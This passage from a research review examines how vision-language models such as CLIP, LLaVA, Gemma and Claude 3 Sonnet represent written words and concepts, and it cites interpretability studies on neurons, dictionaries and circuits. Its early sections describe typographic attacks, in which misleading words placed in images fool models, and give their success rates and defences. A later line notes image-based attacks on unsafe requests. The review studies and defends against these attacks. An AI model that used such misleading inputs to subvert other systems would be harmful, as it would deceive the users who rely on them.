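Goh and colleagues' success rates are harder to explain this way, because they come from a classifier trained on labelled photographs without using class names. In that classifier, dollar signs can raise the score for "piggy bank" only by activating something that helps to identify photographs of piggy banks. "Meow" and a row of dollar signs also don't name the classes they produce. This suggests a link between the string and the subject, although it could be a learned association rather than an understanding of the word.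 "Trash" also has a simpler explanation, since some photographs of bins have that word on them.

CLIP has some neurons that respond to spelling. One responds to words ending in "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on how many letters would have to be changed, added or deleted to turn the text in the image into the string that activates it most.

### How common the error is now

Newer and larger versions of CLIP still make this mistake. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five sizes of CLIP, all with transformer image encoders, on four sets of images with misleading words. The models named the word instead of the object in 31% to 53% of cases. The table lists the models from smallest to largest, with their results on one of these sets, RTA-100, before and after the researchers disabled some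 of the encoder's attention heads.

| CLIP image encoder | Named the word, before | Named the word, after | Named the object, before | Named the object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 30.8% | 12.6% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 39.0% | 21.2% | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 42.0% | 14.4% | 53.4% | 76.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | 45.8% | 23.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 32.5% | 15.3% | 61.0% | 75.7% |

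An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that collects information from some positions and passes it to others. To find the heads that carry the effect, Liu and colleagues added words at known positions in 1,280 photographs and scored the heads in the last fifth of the layers. They took many random directions $u$ in a head's output space and calculated how much each image patch $j$ contributed along each one:

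$$A_j\,\bigl(V_j(u) - F(u)\bigr)$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention the head pays to the patch, $V_j(u)$ is the patch's value along the direction, and $F(u)$ is the attention-weighted average of that value over all patches. A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and it differs from the rest of the image in that direction. The researchers selected heads whose positive contributions came mostly from the patches with writing, which gave 15 heads in ViT-H/14.

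They then stopped these heads from passing any information from the patches to the class token, the vector from which CLIP computes its final embedding. As the table shows, this more than halved the error in three of the five models and nearly halved it in the other two. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one percentage point. So CLIP hardly needs these heads to recognise objects, and written words reach the final embedding by a partly separate route. The experiment does not show whether the heads pass on a word's meaning or its letters, because they would have to attend to the writing in either case.

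Misleading words in an image cause far more errors in some vision-language models than in others. *REVAL* (2025) reports that these typographic attacks cut accuracy by 30% in GLM-4V-9B but by only 1.24% in mPLUG-Owl2. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 images of real objects with misleading words and found that the attacks still worked on state-of-the-art models, especially those with a vulnerable image encoder. Pairing the encoder with a larger language model reduced the errors and improved the system's understanding of the text in the image. The larger model is apparently better at working out whether a question is about the object or the text.

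Disabling text-focused heads helps these systems much less. Liu and colleagues set the output of selected heads to zero and tested the systems on questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 48.2% to 49.8% for Gemma3-12B, and did not change for InternVL3.5-14B. One reason may be that many such systems have no class token, so the researchers had to use the first visual token instead to find the heads. The largest system they tested has 30 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the much larger commercial models of 2026.

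### Matching a written word with a photograph

Leaving out the text encoder is a more direct way to look for meaning. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) rendered class names on a white background, passed them through CLIP's image encoder and checked which was closest to each photograph. The rendered word "playground", for instance, should be the closest to a photograph of a playground.

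The right word came first for 15.58% of the photographs in Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.58% of those in ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.27% and 0.1%. When CLIP used its text encoder for the class names, as it normally does, it scored 37.25% on Places365 and 56.72% on ImageNet. The image encoder therefore connects written words with the things they name, but much more weakly than the full model connects text with images. Some of the matches may be between the letters in the word and letters in the photograph, since photographs of shops and stations often include signs.

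The second experiment supports the spelling explanation. Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as images, and had CLIP match each image to its text among 20,000 candidates. It chose correctly for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the random strings. Most of those strings were almost certainly absent from CLIP's training data, so it must be able to recognize spelling without relying on meaning. Its higher score on real words could come from either their meaning or their more familiar spelling.

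The team then tried to separate the two abilities. They multiplied CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings by a learned matrix $W$, with a penalty on $\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert$ that keeps its rows at right angles and of length 1. With this constraint, $W$ can select part of the space but not stretch or distort it. They trained one matrix to keep spelling and discard objects, and another to do the opposite.

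The "learn to spell" matrix needed only 64 dimensions. It raised the score for matching rendered words to text from 76% to 92% for real words and from 62% to 88% for nonsense words. Accuracy in classifying photographs fell from 56.72% to 0.19%, partly because the matrix was also trained to discard objects. But even a version trained only to match rendered words with text classified 0.99% of the photographs correctly, so CLIP's representation of spelling contains very little information about objects.

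The "forget to spell" matrix kept 256 dimensions and classified 50.37% of the photographs correctly, but matched only 1.39% of real rendered words to their text. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. (The five newer CLIP models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 46% and 58% on this set without any defence, so there has been little progress.)

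These results are good evidence that reading and object recognition occupy largely separate parts of the embedding. They are weaker evidence about whether CLIP reads a word's meaning. The team trained the "forget to spell" matrix to give a photograph the same embedding with and without an overlaid word, which removes everything the word contributes, including any meaning. A more informative test would use a projection that removes only spelling, then check whether an image of the word "playground" still matches playgrounds.

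### A word on top of a picture

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) borrowed a test from psychology in *Language-biased image classification*. People take longer to name a picture with a conflicting word on it, and the delay is greater if the word belongs to a category similar to the picture's. Psychologists generally take this as a sign that words and pictures activate the same representations of meaning. If CLIP's image encoder worked the same way, the word "dog" should disrupt its classification of a picture of a cat more than one of a table.

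The team put 150 words, one at a time, in red letters at the centre of each of 274 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then classified each image using either the broad labels or the specific ones, and the team counted how often the word changed CLIP's answer.

| Word on the image | CLIP chose among broad labels | CLIP chose among specific labels |
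|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific | 28.3% | 74.0% |

The effect was strongest when the word was one of the possible answers. Whether the word was related to the picture made no visible difference. The team used Word2Vec, an older model of word meaning, to measure how close each word was in meaning to CLIP's original answer. The typical similarity in meaning was about the same whether or not the answer had changed, and so was the typical similarity in spelling.

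Lemesle and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 156 images with one another. Adding a word made all the embeddings more alike, but "animal" and "person" had much the same effect, and "animal" did not bring the embeddings of other images particularly close to those of animal pictures. They concluded that CLIP recognises written words and can match them to labels, but that its image encoder does not represent the words in the same way as the things they name.

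Some other data point towards meaning. When a specific word in the image changed CLIP's choice of broad label, the new label fitted the word in 36.3% of cases. For example, "dog" led to "animal". A random choice among the twelve labels would fit about 8% of the time, and "dog" and "animal" have no letters in common. But the text encoder might supply this connection. If the image encoder places the written word "dog" near the text "dog", and the text encoder places "dog" near "animal", the answer will change to "animal" even if the image encoder contains no information about animals.

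The team also tried nonsense words. The word "animal" changed CLIP's answer in 57.7% of cases, the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" in 27% and 28%, and a random string in 18%. Real words apparently have an additional effect, but this comparison covers only four strings. Since even a random string changed some answers, some of the changes in the main experiment probably happened because there were red letters in the middle of the picture.

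### Why the two studies disagree

Materzyńska and colleagues found that the image encoder links written words to the things they name, while Lemesle and colleagues found no representation shared by written words and images. Both mainly used the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, so the model cannot explain the difference, but the stimuli and measures probably can. Materzyńska's team showed words alone on a white background and tested only which word best matched a photograph. Lemesle's team put words on photographs and tested whether similarity in meaning between the two had an effect.

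That second test can miss a link that exists. Suppose that writing a word on an image adds the same vector $v$ to the embedding, whatever the image. For two images with embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$, the dot product becomes

$$(e_1+v)\cdot(e_2+v) = e_1\cdot e_2 + v\cdot e_1 + v\cdot e_2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every pair. If it is large, all the images become more alike while the original groupings remain, as Lemesle and colleagues observed. A link between "animal" and pictures of animals would appear only in the two middle terms, which could be hard to see if most of $v$ represents the mere presence of large red letters.

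Goh and colleagues found that the embeddings of the rendered words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mainly because both were images of black text on white. To correct for this, they subtracted the average embedding of 10,000 rendered words. Apart from words containing "terror", the word closest to "Terrorist" was then "Muslims", at 0.52, an offensive association that does not come from spelling.

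The choice of similarity measure may matter too. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) used text-image similarity to decide which misleading word to put on which image. This raised the attack success rate on CLIP by 21% compared with a random choice. The result is hard to reconcile with Lemesle and colleagues' finding that similarity makes no difference, unless Word2Vec does not capture the kind of similarity that affects CLIP.

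### What remains after controlling for spelling

The clearest way to test whether CLIP reads a word's meaning or its spelling is to use pairs of words that differ in only one of them. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset of synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning. They tracked both through the layers of the image encoder, along with the intrinsic dimension of the representations (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary).

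In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose, but Wang and Ma attribute most of this gain to better separation of similar spellings. For example, suppose the similarity of "torch" to "touch" falls from 0.6 in one layer to 0.4 in a later one, while its similarity to its synonym "flashlight" stays at 0.5. The later layer correctly places "torch" nearer to "flashlight" than to "touch", but only because "torch" and "touch" have moved apart.

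Wang and Ma found clear differences based on meaning only in the final block of layers. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, also found the change in CLIP's deepest layers, where a photograph of a horse becomes closer to the word "horse" than to "house". A plausible reason is that CLIP's loss applies only to the final embeddings, so photographs of horses and images of the word "horse" need to be close together only at the end.

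Lemesle and colleagues compared embeddings from the encoder's final output, so layer depth alone cannot explain why they found no link. Their result still limits the meaning explanation, because whatever CLIP's last layers have learned about a word's meaning is too weak to show up in an uncorrected comparison.

These controls all apply to whole layers or embeddings, but individual neurons may differ in whether they respond to meaning or spelling. CLIP's yellow neuron also responds to the word "banana", which can't be due to shared spelling. Shared spelling probably does explain why another neuron responds to both "Philadelphia" and "Philip".

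## How pictures reach the concept units of a language model, from 2022

GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, learned from text alone, whereas CLIP learned from pictures and captions together. In 2022, researchers found that GPT-J could still describe photographs when they connected it to an image encoder through a single trained matrix. Either the matrix translated pictures into something close to words, or the pictures activated units that GPT-J had developed for text.

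### Captions through a linear adapter

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained only a linear adapter, like the one LLaVA later used, and kept the image encoder and GPT-J frozen. They hypothesized that text-only and image-only models represent concepts similarly enough for a linear map to convert one model's representations into the other's.

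A linear map can do very little on its own. If the encoder represents a picture as $z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2$, with $e_1$ standing for "large" and $e_2$ for "striped", then the adapter $W$ returns

$$W(z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2) = z_1 W e_1 + z_2 W e_2$$

The adapter maps each direction in the encoder's output to the same direction in the language model, whatever else the picture contains. It can therefore match the encoder's concepts to the language model's, but it can't make hippos linearly separable from elephants if they weren't already separable in the encoder's output. Most of the structure that makes captioning possible must already exist in the two frozen models.

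How well this worked depended on the image encoder. Merullo and colleagues compared CLIP, which was trained with captions, NF-ResNet, which was trained with category labels, and BEIT, which was trained on images alone. All three passed on visual properties, such as an animal's size, about equally well, but CLIP and NF-ResNet were better at passing on categories, such as hippo or elephant. With BEIT, the system named only 13% of the animals in one test, and it answered questions about images less accurately than a "blind" model that wasn't given them. A language model can guess a plausible answer from the question and from what photographs usually show, so such an answer is weak evidence that it used the picture.

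### Neurons that turn pictures into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-J for the units that link images to concepts. They chose the version that paired GPT-J with the image encoder BEIT because neither model had been trained on the other's modality. They compared this setup to a question William Molyneux put to the philosopher John Locke in 1688, whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately recognise objects known only by touch. In 2011, researchers tested patients after sight-restoring surgery and found that they could not do so immediately but learned to within days.

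BEIT produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 196 patches of a picture, and the adapter turns each vector into one of 4,096 numbers, the size of GPT-J's word embeddings. The team added the words "A picture of" after the patch vectors, and GPT-J continued the text with a caption.

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, about 459,000 in total. To find the ones behind a caption, the team took its first noun, such as "horse", and gave each neuron $k$ an attribution score at each image patch $p$:

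$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

Here $Z^k_p$ is the neuron's output at that patch, and $y^c$ is the logit of the noun $c$, the raw score that GPT-J converts into a probability. The derivative measures how fast the logit rises as the neuron's output rises. A neuron with an output of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, which is roughly how far the logit would fall if the researchers set the neuron's output to zero. The estimate is rough because the derivative can change as the output falls, but one backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the neurons.

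A high score shows that a neuron helped to produce the noun, but not what it contributes in general. To find that out, the team used the neuron's output weights. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. GPT-J multiplies the final state of the residual stream by a matrix to get a logit for every word in its vocabulary, so multiplying the neuron's vector by the same matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely. For a neuron in layer 14 that was active on horses in photographs, these words included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

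This shortcut ignores whatever later layers do to the vector. It gave recognisable English words for about half of the high-scoring neurons and mostly word fragments or punctuation for the rest.

The team used CLIP to rate how well the recognisable words fitted the pictures. The best neuron for each image scored 23.43 on average, nearly as high as GPT-J's own captions at 23.62. When the team paired the neurons with the wrong images, the average was 21.74. Other highly ranked neurons sometimes fitted much less well. For one picture, the four highest-scoring neurons decoded to animals and kittens, birds and cages, aircraft and flight, and boats and sails. This loose fit is consistent with BEIT's difficulty in passing on categories.

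The neurons also responded selectively to parts of a picture. For 12 categories of object, the areas where they were most active matched the object's outline better than the areas where random neurons from the same layers were most active. In a separate test with ten categories, neurons that the team had selected for one category were more active on new pictures of that category than on pictures of the other categories.

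To test whether GPT-J used these neurons, the team switched them off in order of their scores. Removing 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average and changed the meaning of the captions. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that GPT-J used the group as a whole, but because the group is so large, it does not establish that any single neuron represents a concept such as "horse".

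### Why the translation happens inside the language model

Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the adapter translates pictures into words by checking whether its outputs lie close to the embeddings of relevant words. For each patch, they found the five nearest word embeddings and compared them with the neighbours of random vectors. For a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest words included "vanilla", "Heritage", "cement" and "Caribbean". Across 1,000 pictures, the CLIP score for how well the words matched the picture was 19.17 for real patches and 19.22 for random vectors, a difference easily explained by chance. Nouns from human descriptions scored 27.89.

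The team concluded that the adapter's outputs fit GPT-J's input space but do not yet correspond to relevant words, and that the translation happens deeper in the model. Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

The adapter's outputs must still contain information about the picture, since GPT-J has no other source for it. The experiment shows only that this information does not lie along the directions of individual words. The adapter may have learned other directions that activate the right neurons a few layers later. Schwettmann and colleagues said they did not know how the neurons' concepts were assembled from earlier representations.

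"Multimodal" also has a narrower meaning here than it did for CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. The horse neuron activates on pictures of horses and makes words about horses more likely as output. A cross-modal feature must also activate when GPT-J receives the word "horse" as input, and these measurements do not establish that the neuron does. A neuron that makes "horse" more likely might instead activate on the words that usually come before it, such as "she rode her".

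### How the search method affects the neurons found

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for similar neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two widely used image-reading models. Their score for neuron $i$ and word $t$ needs no derivative:

$$s_{i,t} = o_i\,(w_i \cdot v_t)$$

Here $o_i$ is the neuron's activation just before the model produces the word, $w_i$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $v_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the word's logit. The score includes only what the neuron adds directly to that logit. It leaves out any effect an early neuron has by activating later ones, which a derivative would include. This probably helps explain why Pan and colleagues found their neurons mainly in the higher layers.

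They reported that the neurons were stable when they shuffled the patches of an image or used other images of the same thing, and that disturbing the neurons could reduce the output to gibberish. They also reported that the neurons were specific, because the neurons contributed more to related words than to random ones. That comparison is nearly circular, because they defined a neuron's related words as the ones it makes most likely.

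Pan and colleagues also used the neurons to replace one word in a caption with another. For each neuron that supports the old word, with vector $v_0$, they adjusted the neuron's output vector $w$ to a new value $w'$ that minimizes

$$o\,(w' \cdot v_0 - w' \cdot v_1) + \beta\,\lVert w' - w \rVert$$

The first part decreases as the neuron shifts its support to the new word, whose vector is $v_1$, and the second part penalizes large changes that could disturb other words. The procedure does not require retraining the model or change the neuron's input weights, so the neuron still responds to the same pictures and only its effect on the output changes.

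Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared both scores with their own method in MiniGPT-4, another image-reading model. They edited an object out of a photograph and looked for neurons that became less active at the image patches, then kept those whose derivatives showed that they supported the object's name. They tested each method by adding random noise to the activations of the neurons it selected and having the model write a new caption.

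The three sets of neurons gave very different results for a photograph of a bear. Adding noise to Sato and Takagi's neurons made the caption describe a large, dark-haired man on a rocky outcropping. Adding it to the neurons that Schwettmann's score selected turned the caption into a string of Rs. The caption still described a grizzly bear when the noise was in Pan's neurons. Across 90 images, noise in Schwettmann's neurons suppressed the right object but also damaged captions about other things, while noise in Pan's had relatively little effect on either. The test may be unfair to Pan's method, because that method scores neurons at the last token before the output, whereas Sato and Takagi averaged its scores over the image patches and added the noise there.

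The three methods also found neurons in different layers of the same model. Schwettmann's method found them mostly in the earlier layers, Sato and Takagi's in the middle and later layers, and Pan's in the final layer. Any claim about the location of a model's multimodal neurons therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

### How many neurons respond to both

These methods start from a word in a caption and look for the neurons responsible for it. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) instead classified all 352,256 neurons in the feed-forward layers of LLaVA 1.5. They ran the model on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and, for each neuron, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. After scaling activations from 0 to 10, they counted an example as visual if more than four image tokens exceeded 2, and as textual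 if more than two text tokens exceeded 3. An example could be both or neither. They classified each neuron by the most common result among its 50 examples.

| Type of neuron | Share with over 80% of examples of that type |
|---|---|
| Text | 14.2% |
| Visual | 5.4% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% |
| Unknown (little response to either) | 5.7% |

About 19,000 neurons responded consistently to both text and images, but 69% of all neurons did not fit any category this clearly. These shares depend on thresholds that the team chose, and neurons below the thresholds still affected the model's performance. Removing the 3.2% of neurons most clearly classified as unknown lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 64.1%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 62.9%.

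Most of the multimodal neurons that the team inspected responded to the same thing in pictures and in text. One neuron responded to doughnuts in the picture and to the word in the description. Another responded to zebras and to words such as "walking" and "standing". GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each neuron in a sample. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text tokens, and Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in images, used it to predict the activations on image tokens. For multimodal neurons, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged only 0.235, so a short label such as "doughnuts" leaves out most of what a typical neuron does.

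The share of multimodal neurons is hard to interpret because each description was about the picture that accompanied it, and attention in LLaVA can carry information from the picture to the text tokens. A neuron may therefore be active on the word "doughnuts" partly because the model has just processed a picture of doughnuts. Running the same descriptions without pictures would show whether the neuron also responds to the text alone.

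### When pictures begin to fit a dictionary learned from text

Another way to test whether pictures activate a language model's existing concepts is to use a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations for text. If an image token's activation vector is a sum of a few concepts that the model also uses for text, the autoencoder should be able to reconstruct it from a few latents.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) set up this test in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, using a trained linear adapter to connect a frozen CLIP image encoder to Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also frozen. The system performed comparably to the first version of LLaVA on several benchmarks. Because Gemma's weights had not changed, the team could use Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that covers every layer of the text-only model. These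 dictionaries were trained only on text, like the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that contains the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

They measured how accurately each layer's dictionary rebuilt the image tokens, and what fraction of its latents it used. Both measures are necessary because an autoencoder activates latents even for a vector it cannot represent. The made-up dictionary from earlier in this report has the directions (1, 0) for "bridge", (0.6, 0.8) for "fog" and (−1, 0) for "desert". An image token with the activation vector (0, −5) resembles none of them, but the encoder still gives "bridge" a value of 3.75, and the decoder returns (3.75, 0), with a squared error of about 39. A researcher who looked only at the active latent would conclude that the picture showed a bridge.

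The team therefore also checked what the latents meant, using descriptions based on the texts that activated them. For each of 1,000 pictures, they took the three strongest latents, after excluding ones that were active on many inputs. They then asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. As a baseline, they gave Gemma the relevant information in words.

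Around layer 18 of 26, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents fell, and the descriptions matched the pictures much more often. This is more direct evidence for cross-modal features than the captioning experiments, because latents learned and described from text alone became active for pictures of the same things. The test's main weakness is that one match among three latents counted as a success, so it does not show how much of a picture's content the latents cover, or how reliably the latent for a given concept becomes active.

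### What visual training does to the dictionary

Most image-reading models also update the language model during visual training, which could change its concepts. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied this in LLaVA-More, a model built from CLIP's image encoder and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They began with a dictionary for the original Llama and continued training it on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 pictures with questions. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so the team could compare its direction before and after:

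$$c_f = \cos\left(d_f^{\,\mathrm{before}},\, d_f^{\,\mathrm{after}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the direction did not change. A direction that rotates 53 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), has a value of 0.6.

The team trained separate versions of the dictionary on the text tokens, the image tokens and both. The text version stayed close to the original dictionary at every layer and left 0.5% of the variance in its activations unexplained, compared with 3.7% for the image version. The image version's directions rotated strongly in the early layers but stayed closer to the originals in deeper ones. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that the model's representations of pictures come to resemble those of text only in later layers. A version that started from random directions left the most variance unexplained, 5.0%, so the text dictionary was a useful starting point even for a model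 that handles images.

The early rotation could have occurred even if visual training left the language model's concepts unchanged, because the image version had to represent the adapter's outputs, which would not have fitted the original dictionary even in an unchanged Llama. The team therefore used the text version to look for changes in the model itself. They called a latent "adapted" if it was active on the questions about pictures and its direction was among the 25% that had rotated most. About 5% of latents met both conditions.

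*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two more models and found shares of about 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. The rule always selects the most rotated quarter of latents, even if every rotation is small, so the shares can't exceed 25% and depend heavily on how many of those latents were active. They therefore don't measure how much visual training changed each model.

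Latents that are active when a model is asked about a picture may also be responding to the question's wording. When Batra and colleagues replaced questions about position with neutral prompts, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged, only about 60% of the candidate latents for spatial relations remained active. They also kept the text fixed and changed the image, which lowered the selected latents' average activation. The remaining latents seem to respond to the picture, although the team measured them at text tokens.

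### Two paths to "Mars"

The dictionary studies show at what depth pictures resemble text, but not which features affect which others. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, tried to trace these connections in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations they receive. Replacing each feed-forward layer with its transcoder produces an approximate copy of the model that uses sparse features to compute those layers' outputs.

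For a given picture and prompt, the team estimated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. If the source feature has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target, the contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

When the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps are held at their values for that input, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. The researchers simplified the resulting large graph by hand, grouping features with similar functions.

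The supplement to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* describes an example in which the model receives a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". A general visual feature for planets leads to increasingly specific ones, and finally to a single feature for Mars that combines the planet's appearance with the meaning of the word. This joint feature contributes more than any other to the answer "Mars". The visual features for planets also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither.

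To test the graph, the team suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated the ones they had found for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth, so the visual path controls the answer in this example. The test does not show that the same joint feature would respond to Mars in text without a picture, since the team took the replacement features from another image.

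A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs, so resemblance and wording can both contribute to one answer. When the model miscounted the fingers on a six-fingered hand, the team traced the error to a feature that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five, an association that is usually right.

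Yang and colleagues found features that combined visual and verbal meaning mainly from about layer 20 onward, though numerals in a picture activated number features earlier. They studied one model and a handful of hand-labelled cases, so layer 20 is a rough estimate. It is similar in relative depth to Venhoff and colleagues' result, but much later than Schwettmann and colleagues'.

| Study | Language model or system | What the researchers looked for | Depth |
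|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-J | Neurons that support a caption's first noun | Mostly layers 5 to 10 of 28 |
| Pan and colleagues | LLaVA, InstructBLIP | Neurons that directly raise a noun's logit | Mostly higher layers |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 | Neurons active on both image and text tokens | More common in the higher of 32 layers |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Image tokens that fit a text dictionary | About layer 18 of 26 |
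| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Features that combine visual and verbal meaning | Mainly from layer 20 of 34 |

The early neurons in GPT-J may be consistent with the later results. A neuron in layer 6 can add a component for "horse" while the residual stream still consists mostly of the adapter's output. A text dictionary will fit the residual stream well only when such components make up most of it, which may take many more layers. The scoring method probably contributes to the difference too, since Schwettmann's score also favoured earlier layers in MiniGPT-4.

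### Whether directions found in text work on pictures

If a model uses one representation for text and images, a direction computed from text alone should change how the model handles a picture. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested this with task vectors, which are activation vectors that summarize what the model is supposed to do. For example, researchers can compute a task vector from written examples that pair countries with their capitals, then insert it while the model processes a picture of a country's flag. If the model names the capital, the vector has carried the task from text to images.

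Luo and colleagues found that such transfer worked across a range of tasks and models. Inserting the single vector worked better than giving the model the full examples or instructions in the other modality, but they found this advantage only when the modalities differed. They could also compute the vector from an instruction without examples, or take it from the original language model and use it in the version trained on images. The last result means that visual training left at least some of the language model's task representations usable.

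However, Luo and colleagues' results support shared representations of tasks more than shared representations of concepts. A vector for the task "name the capital" can work on a picture even if the model represents France differently in photographs and in text, as long as both representations lead to "Paris".

For individual concepts, the available interventions come close to this test without quite meeting it. GPT-J's neurons had learned only from text, and removing them changed its captions, but Schwettmann and colleagues had used pictures to select them. Naghashyar and colleagues started from a text dictionary, but adapted it to a model that was answering questions about pictures. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation vector $y$, they computed

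$$y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

so that removing (1, 0) from (5, 4) leaves (0, 4). They did this only at the text tokens and left the image tokens unchanged. Removing a direction for "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 percentage points, and removing one for "beside" lowered it by 8. Accuracy on general questions about images fell by less than one point, and removing random directions usually had little effect.

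Batra and colleagues found average losses of 10 to 15 points on spatial questions in their three models, and losses of 6 to 31 points for individual directions. These figures probably overstate the typical effect, because the team tested each direction on examples that activated it strongly. Removing directions related to unsafe requests also reduced the success rate of image-based attacks by an average of 24%.

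Improving the models' answers was harder than impairing them. Batra and colleagues' steering method raised accuracy over ordinary single-layer steering by an average of 3.6 points on spatial questions and 1.8 points on reading text in images. The method combined a dictionary direction with steering at several other layers, so these small gains may not come from the dictionary direction. The team also steered only the text tokens, which could change how the model uses a picture in its answer without changing how it represents the picture.

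## Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary features and images, 2024

The experiments on GPT-J, LLaVA and Gemma used open models, which any researcher can examine. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported cross-modal features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They had trained their dictionaries on text alone, but features for a bridge, tourist attractions and backdoors in computer code also became active when the model received related images.

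### Three dictionaries trained on text

The team trained sparse autoencoders of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

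| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The autoencoders were trained on text that resembled part of Sonnet's own training data. This text came without images, so the activations Sonnet produces for a photograph were very unlike anything the autoencoders had learned to reconstruct.

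### Why training on text alone gives better evidence

A dictionary trained on text and images together can contain a latent that responds to a concept in both, even if the model uses a different direction for each. Suppose a model represents a bridge as (1, 0) in text and as (0.6, 0.8) in photographs. An autoencoder with enough latents can use one for each direction. If latents are scarce, it can cover both with a single latent that points halfway between them, along (0.89, 0.45). This leaves a squared error of only 0.2 on each vector and frees a latent for something else. Researchers would then find one bridge feature in a model that has two directions for bridges.

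Training on text alone rules out this compromise, because nothing in it rewards a latent for responding to images. If a latent learned from text also activates on photographs of the same concept, the overlap must come from the model. The team could also interpret a feature from text, then test that interpretation on images.

The overlap may still be partial. In the same example, a text latent along (1, 0) has an activation of 0.6 on the photograph, but the decoder returns only (0.6, 0), which misses 64% of the vector's squared length. Templeton and colleagues gave no reconstruction error for images, so their results show that Sonnet's representations of text and images overlap, but not by how much.

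Sonnet also differs from GPT-J, which was trained only on text before researchers connected it to an image encoder. Anthropic built Sonnet to accept images, so the model may have acquired the shared directions while learning to process images. Researchers cannot determine from a text-only dictionary whether the directions arose this way or from training on text alone.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

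The best-documented case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the 34M dictionary. Nearly all of its strongest activations on text are on references to the bridge. It also responds more weakly to mentions of similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and monuments elsewhere.

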